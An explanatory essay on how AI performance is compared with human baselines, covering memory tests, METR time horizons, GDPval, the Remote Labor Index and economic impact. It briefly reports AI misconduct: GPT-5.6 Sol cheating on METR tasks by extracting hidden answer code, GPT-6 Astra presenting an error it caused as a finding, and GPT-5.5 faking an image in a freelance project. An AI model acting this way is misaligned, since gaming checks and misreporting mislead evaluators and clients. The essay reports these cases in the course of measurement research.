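A test can measure something different when a machine takes it. In one memory test, people hear 16 words and recall as many as they can, over five rounds. People recalled about 7 words in the first round and improved with practice. The models recalled 13.5 in the first round and did not improve. The models could still see the list, so their scores measured something closer to copying than to learning.

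In digit-span tests, the models were also better than people at repeating long lists but worse at reversing short ones. They repeated nine digits in order correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but reversed three digits correctly only 61% of the time, against 96% for people. Whether the models appear to have better or worse working memory than people therefore depends on which of these tasks an examiner uses.

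The models' metacognition scores, which show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, depended on how Hou and colleagues measured confidence. When models stated their confidence in words or numbers, they scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.71. But a language model also assigns a probability to each possible answer before it gives one. In the 41 models where the researchers could read enough of these probabilities, the probabilities scored 0.76, slightly better than people. The models therefore had information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence did not express. The researchers also asked models to bet on their answers, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet, including one that always bet low even though it was right 87% of the time.

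### The best tests available?

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their choice by calling CHC theory the "most empirically validated model of human intelligence". It draws on more than a century of factor analysis, and nearly all the major IQ tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. They also start from people because no other example of general intelligence exists. They acknowledge that psychologists dispute the theory and refer readers to a critique.

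*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, adds a practical advantage of using CHC theory. The theory fixed the list of abilities in advance, so a developer whose model fails at memory cannot drop memory from the list without openly revising the definition. A system also has to do well across the whole list. But the paper separates the theory's origins from the choices that AI researchers made later, such as how to adapt the tests and how much weight to give each ability. The century of evidence behind the theory does not cover those choices, including the decision to count speed as a tenth of general intelligence.

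The theory also could not have found every human ability, because factor analysis detects abilities from differences between people, and an ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no differences in scores. Almost every adult retains new memories from one day to the next, so psychologists had little reason to test for this. Machines can completely lack abilities like this. Hendrycks and colleagues did detect GPT-5's failure to store memories, but they had to write tasks about yesterday's conversation and last weekend's movie to do so.

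Their test can be useful as a checklist even if models' scores don't group into the same factors as people's. A model that cannot remember yesterday's instructions has a real weakness, whether or not memory scores correlate across models. In people, the factors give a reason to generalize from a short test. In Hou and colleagues' human data, digit span had a correlation of 0.32 with the n-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and spot those that match one a few steps earlier. Among the models, the correlation was only 0.08. A psychologist can therefore use a person's score on one task to make a modest guess about the other, but a model has to be tested on both.

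## Which people, under what conditions, set the yardstick?

A percentile is meaningful only relative to a specified group of people. For their ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. They want the sample to cover a wide range of human ability and to help predict how systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge gained through schooling. Morris and colleagues had compared systems with adults who have the skill being tested, and Genewein and colleagues used the median human. Google DeepMind researchers have therefore used three comparison groups since 2023.

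### One score, five groups

Suppose an AI system scores 70 out of 100 on a bookkeeping exam. The human scores below are invented and follow a bell curve within each group.

| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | Share of the group the AI beats |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All adults | 40 | 15 | 98% |
| Adults with a secondary education | 45 | 15 | 95% |
| Working bookkeepers | 65 | 10 | 69% |
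| Senior accountants | 80 | 8 | 11% |
| The best person alive | 98 | n/a | 0% |

The system scores far higher on the exam than the typical adult, slightly higher than the typical bookkeeper and lower than almost nine in ten senior accountants. Whether its score counts as human-level therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

The right group depends on what the comparison is for. A firm that wants to replace its bookkeeper should look at the third row. A small shop owner who does their own accounts should look at the first or second, because the machine would take over work now done by an amateur.

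The best person is the hardest comparison to make. Burnell and colleagues mention a stricter test in which a system has to match the highest score in the sample, but they point out that a maximum's uncertainty is difficult to estimate. One reason is that the highest score tends to rise with sample size. Given the figures in the table, the best of 20 bookkeepers would score about 84 on average, the best of 100 about 90, and the best of 1,000 about 97. A system that scored 92 would usually beat everyone in a sample of 20 but lose to someone in a sample of 1,000.

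### What else moves a baseline

Small samples also make averages unreliable. If researchers tested only four of these bookkeepers, the four would average more than 70 about one time in six. The researchers would then report that the system was worse than the average bookkeeper, when it is better. With 100 bookkeepers this would almost never happen. Readers often cannot check for this, because 28 of the 49 reports in which *HumanVQA* found a human baseline did not give the number of participants.

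The same people can also score very differently under different conditions. The HumanVQA researchers took questions about images from ten benchmarks and cut each question to two possible answers. They showed each image either for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to move their eyes, or for as long as the participant wanted. The question appeared either only after the image or both before and after it. The 100 online participants were right 67% of the time when they glimpsed the image before seeing the question, and 81% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people's score with a glimpse, but only six beat their score with the question first and unlimited time.

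The researchers recommend the 81% condition as the standard because it most resembles how models take these tests, but they don't regard it as the best that people can do. Participants could not zoom in, and some of the objects they had to find may have been too small to see on the screen. On V*, a benchmark that depends on fine detail, people scored only 61% even in this condition, not much better than guessing. The published human score on V* is 99%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because they come from different selections of questions and different answer formats, but a model that scored 80% would be above one and below the other.

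The answer format also affects people's scores. When the researchers restored the original two to five options on some of the questions, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, more than the 14-point difference between the easiest and hardest viewing conditions.

Pay can affect how hard people try. Someone on a flat fee earns more per hour by rushing, while a bonus for correct answers gives them a reason to be careful. Practice also helps. In Hou and colleagues' memory test, people recalled more words with each round, so a baseline from the first round would be lower than one from the fifth. A language model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions, and few human participants will have had comparable practice.

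Burnell and colleagues' rule is that people and machines should work under the same conditions, including the same instructions, worked examples and answer format, but it doesn't settle which tools to allow. Psychologists usually take tools away to isolate a mental ability, whereas a firm expects its bookkeeper to use a spreadsheet. A study of mental arithmetic and a study of bookkeeping could both follow the rule and produce very different baselines.

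Researchers have started to specify what a report on a human baseline should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, as well as any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without a human baseline explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, including the parts that don't concern baselines. All three reports contained several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

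### Human time as a unit

Most baselines measure how many answers people get right, but METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures how long people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself may need only twenty minutes. The horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model can keep working.

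According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. About four people attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the task counts as a four-hour task, because four is the square root of two times eight.

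METR then gives the tasks to a model, usually six times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. To predict the model's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*, METR fits a curve:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). When *p* is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

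The task length at which a model succeeds half the time can be much longer than the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts these lengths at 12 hours and 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, these figures imply a drop of about a third per doubling. The model would then succeed at about 70% of three-hour tasks, 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

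Huxiu's figures may belong to an older model. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary from April, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February. I would use Huxiu's figures to illustrate the curve, not as a measurement of GPT-6 Astra.

Even when a 50% figure is correct, a model's reliability can vary from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was once estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

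### What METR has measured

METR's estimates are more cautious than the press figures. *Time Horizon 1.1*, its January 2026 revision, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The suite had a ceiling effect because it contained too few tasks that the best models could not do.

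In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how cheating was treated. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If a contractor had done this, METR would presumably not have counted the time, but when a model does it, someone has to decide whether the run is a failure, a success or no evidence.

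Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the new tasks need judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, and models scored the arguments worse than people did. A program can mark most of METR's older tasks, so a horizon based on them is weak evidence of how well models do work that needs judgment.

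### How far the answer depends on who was timed

If METR had timed people who took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double without any change in the models. METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing familiar work, because its contractors start each task with little background. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same project for years might need much less time, and the same model would have a shorter horizon if measured against that person.

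METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Across the whole suite of 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had relied on an expert's estimate for 29%. The horizons of the strongest models depend most on the long tasks, so the human yardstick is weakest for the models people most want to measure.

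*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how much the horizons depend on the people who were timed. People vary a lot in how long they take, and a systematic error as large as that variation would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours and twenty minutes to a little over twelve hours. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase is expected because METR's method uses only the times of people who finish a task, so if two people finish and two give up, it leaves out the two who found the task harder.

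The growth rate is much more robust. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change how fast they grow, but an error that differs between short and long tasks would. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look too short and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

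Changing the tasks had a bigger effect than changing assumptions about the people. With the January suite, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, down from 165 with the old one. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. Most of these shifts came from the new selection of tasks and from chance differences between runs.

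Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon still has an advantage over a bare score, because it shows how long a person would take.

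*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), argues that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. Naam compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence against treating a horizon as the length of a real job that an AI can take over. It is weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since those tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and need no knowledge of a company's projects. METR warns that most jobs differ from its tasks in these ways.

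### Is "human" a group at all?

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the more basic objection that "human" is an ill-defined comparison class. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is also no standard set of tasks for comparing a machine with them, no agreed way to combine the results and no fixed budget of time or equipment. Majumdar concludes that human-level intelligence is a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI. Choosing a representative group would not fix the definition, in Majumdar's view, because people are not general either. They are adapted to the tasks of their own surroundings and routinely fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

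The objection is right about the phrase "human-level" when it is used without qualification. Whether a system is human-level depends partly on the people it is compared with, so it can lose the label without changing. If better training raised the average bookkeeper's score from 65 to 75, the system in the earlier example would drop from the 69th percentile to the 31st.

But a relative statement can still be true or false. A growth chart that puts a child at the 90th percentile of height for her age is meaningful even though another country's chart would look different. "This system outscored 69% of 200 working bookkeepers on this exam, in one hour, with spreadsheets" is the same kind of statement, and another team could check it by testing 200 more. Majumdar's definition of AGI is also relative, since it depends on a stated set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance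 and a budget of resources. Adding a stated group of people to that list seems no more objectionable. Majumdar's point that people are not general is a good reason not to use "human-level" to mean "general", but it does not affect the comparison with the bookkeepers.

### Comparing machines with the spread of human answers

An average conceals how much people disagree. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used 30 items from each of nine tests of abilities such as detecting irony and judging whether an action is morally permissible. Each item had one official answer, which the 117 participants agreed with only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of recognising supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. For instance, the official answer for the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations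 or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 is definitely supportive.

A model that scored 90% on the supportive-language test would therefore be twice as accurate as people. Calling it superhuman would be strange, because it would only be better at matching the judgments of whoever chose the official answers.

Ying and colleagues propose comparing the model's answers with the whole range of human answers. Suppose 60% of people consider an action permissible and 40% do not. A model that answers "permissible" every time gets full marks against the majority answer but misses the disagreement. A model that answers "permissible" in 60 of 100 runs matches the population.

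A model can match the range of answers in a population without answering like any one person. Ying and colleagues give the example of the Dress, a photograph whose colours people see very differently. Each person is quite sure of what they see, but a model could match the population by switching between the answers at random. They therefore also want researchers to check whether a model that represents a particular person or group answers related questions consistently. Answers can also vary widely for mundane reasons, such as a badly worded question that people understood in different ways.

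Ying and colleagues recommend this method for tests of whether a machine is human-like, especially where no answer is objectively correct. It would be a poor way to test bookkeeping, where a model that reproduced the usual range of human mistakes would get the accounts wrong. The spread of human answers also depends on who is asked. The participants were recruited on Prolific, and a different population might divide 80 to 20 on an action that these people split 60 to 40.

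## Does AI do a paid worker's job as well as the worker?

In 2005 Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which scores machines by the share of paid jobs they could perform acceptably.

Slides from one of Nilsson's lectures list the employment test and the Turing test as ways we might know that a machine was intelligent. His sample jobs include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, ranks the employment test as more demanding than a test that requires a robot to attend university and earn a degree.

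Testing AI on paid jobs appealed to people who were dissatisfied with the Turing test. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) lists the usual complaints, including that Turing's test depends too much on language and has no connection to the physical world. Those complaints don't apply to a job like roofer's helper, which involves physical work. The share of jobs AI can do can also rise gradually, whereas the Turing test is all or nothing. Employers already have standards for acceptable work, so AI researchers don't have to invent any.

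Nilsson's share is still ambiguous, because it could mean a share of job titles, of workers or of wages. It is also expensive to measure, since someone would have to try a machine in thousands of jobs. Researchers have instead taken samples of paid work and had people compare the machine's version with a professional's.

### Office work: GDPval

OpenAI built the broadest of these samples for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

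People from these occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The median task among the 220 used for the published scores takes a professional about five hours.

Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked the deliverables without being told who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

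Of the seven models Patwardhan and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. This is a little further from parity than it looks, because ties count in the model's favor and a model exactly as good as the professionals would therefore score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 55%. Any two graders reached the same verdict only 71% of the time.

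### How much of the score is layout?

Claude's lead came largely from how its documents looked. It did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on plain text and was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares.

Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote GPT-5 a long prompt about fonts, page layout and checking its own files. In it, they told the model to convert every page to an image and look at it, which it had previously done only 15% of the time. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

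It is fair to mark a report down for black squares, because a client would send it back. New formatting instructions could remove the squares without making GPT-5 a better financial analyst. The win rate measures the finished product, so it depends on the model's harness and instructions as well as its knowledge of finance.

The 47.6% figure is out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professionals in about 71% of comparisons, and several generations of models have appeared since. Most newer evidence about paid work comes from other tests.

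### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

A month after OpenAI's results, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published a test on which AI did much worse. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of work, and the professionals who did them reported that they cost $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

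An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files and must deliver the whole project. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority judge the AI's work acceptable to such a client and at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

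The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were cheaper than average, with a combined price of $1,720, or 1.2% of the total.

Many of the failures were crude. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In one set of architectural pictures, the house looked different from one view to the next. The agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

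The test is harsh on machines in two ways. Evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's, because they use it as the reference. The professional also scores 100% by definition, because the collection includes only projects that someone had completed successfully. A second freelancer who received the same briefs and could not ask the client questions would probably have failed some of them too. A fair human baseline would be below 100%, though surely far above 2.5%.

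### From 2.5% to 16%

By mid-2026 the best automation rate had risen more than sixfold. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported 16.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Evaluators could score only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, equivalent to 38 of the 240 projects.

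| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---:|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some of the increase comes from better harnesses rather than from the models themselves. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional programs on a full desktop computer and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second AI agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. A client could use the same arrangement, so this doesn't make the scores unfair.

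Later models have probably changed the figure again. Weakness at operating software had held agents back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long per task.

Outsiders can't check most of these judgments because the researchers keep 230 projects private to keep developers from training models on them. *Remote Labor Index*, an entry in the benchmark catalogue of the research group Epoch AI, gives the test a verdict of "Not enough info".

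### Why the two tests disagreed

In the autumn of 2025, AI seemed close to matching professionals when judged by GDPval, but able to do almost none of their work when judged by the Remote Labor Index. The choice of models does not explain the gap, because GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the work | Tasks that professionals based on their own jobs | Projects that freelancers had completed |
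| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, designs, video, audio, web apps |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Do graders know which work is human? | Not officially | Yes |
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

One difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is how much guidance the machine gets. A GDPval request may include instructions on where to find the data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what the finished document should look like. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut these instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Freelance clients usually write for a specialist who already knows how to do the job. But the Remote Labor Index includes the brief and all the necessary files, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

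An agent also has more chances to fail on a whole project than on a single document. If a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. People often notice a mistake a few steps after making it, but the 2025 agents were bad at checking their own work, particularly when that meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game they had just written.

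The mix of work may matter most. A hypothetical agent that produces acceptable written work 45% of the time and acceptable 3D models and videos 1% of the time would score about 43% on a test with 95% written work. The same agent would score about 3% if only 5% of the test were written work. The real tests are not quite this lopsided, but Mazeika and colleagues make a similar point about GDPval. They say it covers kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing and web search, and consider it evidence that AI could help workers, not that it could finish their projects.

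The evidence that AI does worse on longer tasks is mixed. On GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, the newer models' success did not fall with the time a person had needed, and if anything it rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided against reporting time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder for AI. It gives the example of transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician but still beyond the models, while the models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

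Neither score measures the share of paid work that AI could do in 2025. GDPval leaves out manual work and work that depends on talking to colleagues. The Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and most workers don't freelance there.

### What the newest models do at real work

In a narrower test, Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do day to day, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short research article (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague.

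*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, so the 65% score does not mean they could do 65% of the work.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A careless human researcher might also set the limit too low, but a supervisor would worry much more about the false finding.

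In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. None of the six models tested, including these two, met the standard for an employee.

The result comes from one small research organisation with high standards for charts, so it may not apply to other workplaces, such as an insurance office. Epoch's method also misses some progress, because removing each task once a machine masters it leaves only work that machines can't do yet. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

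Models also score much higher with partial credit than on finished work alone in *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long professional workflows in 55 sub-industries. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, and an overall score of 77.4%. GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% of the tasks and scores 73.1% overall. Either measure can show how fast models are improving, but someone who wants to hand over the work needs the pass rate.

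### From tasks to jobs

Even a machine that passed every task in these tests might not be able to do a whole job. If a bookkeeper has 20 regular duties and a machine performs 18 of them acceptably, it has done 90% of the duties but none of the job in Nilsson's sense, because the firm still needs a bookkeeper. The firm may need fewer bookkeepers, or a less experienced one, an important effect that Nilsson's share would not capture.

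The duties these tests leave out are often hard to write down, such as working out what someone wants. A business owner who asks for "the March figures" may want to know whether the business can afford a van, and the worker has to find that out. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. It recommends using the model where somebody has already made the goal clear. In GDPval, the person who wrote the request had already done this.

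Both big tests leave out work with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need communication between people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and any other work that involves a team or a conversation with the client. They note that an agent with a perfect automation rate might still be worse than people at the excluded work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, which he notes are just one part of most jobs.

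**Responsibility.** When a bookkeeper files a false tax return, the business owner can dismiss them and sometimes sue. A firm that uses a machine needs someone else to answer for the accounts, and that person will want to read them first. Better scores reduce this problem only slowly, because a rare error can be very expensive. When professionals re-examined work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human in GDPval, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar", but they rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. An owner who can't tell in advance where the catastrophic errors will be has to check everything.

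### The cost of checking

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what checking does to the savings. A professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *H* the time a person needs for the task and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

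On average, the tasks took people 404 minutes and the reviews took 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, which is 90 times as fast as a person. But with its win rate of 39%, the whole procedure takes about 360 minutes, 11% less than doing the task without AI. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the procedure takes about an hour longer than working without AI. Leaving aside the model's own time, the win rate has to exceed 27% (109 divided by 404) for the procedure to save time.

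This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because people can repair a mediocre draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the damage from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which makes it too optimistic about those cases.

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took only 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which a client who needed the AI wouldn't have. Using another AI to check the work doesn't work well yet either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the crude 3D model that was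 supposed to have produced it.

Failed attempts also cost money. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with a median human price of $200. At an automation rate of 15.8%, each accepted project would have cost about $950 if every attempt had used the full allowance, compared with an average human price of $633. Most attempts stayed below the limit, and a sensible client would use the model only for the kinds of project it is good at. But the model is worth much less to a client who can't predict which projects it will complete acceptably.

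### When the price falls

Economic tests usually value work at the price people charge for it, but that price falls once a machine can do the work cheaply. Suppose a firm pays its bookkeeper $3,000 a month, $2,000 for entering invoices and $1,000 for advice. A machine that enters invoices perfectly can do two-thirds of the job by value. Once competition has cut the price of entering invoices to $20, the whole job is worth $1,020, and the same machine does about 2% of it by value. Definitions of AGI that refer to "economically valuable work", as OpenAI's does, therefore need to specify the date of the prices they use.

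Mazeika and colleagues account for cheaper work with a measure they call autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of a fixed bundle of projects falls when each project goes to the cheapest worker, human or machine, who can complete it. If three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,200, and an agent can do only the first, for $20, the total falls from $2,000 to $1,820 and autoflation is 9%. The measure estimates how much today's clients could save, but not what they would do with the savings, such as ordering ten times as many logos.

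Prices also affect which tests are worth running. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that many tasks already can't justify the price of Fable 5.2, so anyone tracking the best models should look at fields where extra ability is worth paying for, such as chip design and drug-related biology. This is sensible advice for an investor, but a test that followed it would be a poor employment test because it would deliberately leave out most jobs.

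The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, has a deeper objection to reading any of these scores as a forecast. New technology often changes the whole process instead of taking over one person's part in it, so human-level ability may be irrelevant to whether a machine is useful or replaces anyone. Online banking, for example, let customers stop going to the counter without needing a machine that could do everything a bank clerk does there.

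### Scores and the economy

If machines are this good, the effect should show up in economic statistics, but so far the signs are modest. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

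These figures are compatible with the high scores. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption a lagging indicator and mention electricity and computers, which took years or decades to spread because firms had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. A factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Nilsson's test measures what machines could do, so an employer's reluctance to use them doesn't lower the score.

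AI may also be able to do real work and still have little effect on overall productivity. If a quarter of firms used AI for a tenth of their working hours and saved 11% of that time, as in the GPT-5 calculation, total hours would fall by less than 0.3%. That is too little to detect in a productivity figure that changes by more than that from one quarter to the next. If the same firms halved the time, total hours would fall by 1.25%, which would be easier to see. The shares of firms and hours are invented, but the example shows that output per hour depends at least as much on how widely people use AI as on how good it is.

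Slow adoption isn't evidence that the scores are right, either, because the statistics would look much the same if AI were excellent and firms were slow to adopt it, or if firms had tried it and found checking its work too expensive. Epoch's results favour the second explanation for at least some work. Hong and colleagues suggest that work which meets 65% of the requirements has little economic effect because a person still has to find and fix every mistake, and that a machine takes over a task only when it meets all of them. If they are right, the effects could arrive rather suddenly, with machines taking over many tasks within a few years of each other.

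### The Turing trap

Some economists think comparing machines with workers is a mistake even when the comparison is accurate. Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that aiming to match people steers developers towards machines that replace workers rather than ones that let workers do new things. He imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job of the time, such as herding sheep and making pots. The Greeks would have plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most of the value created since then has come from things nobody could make before.

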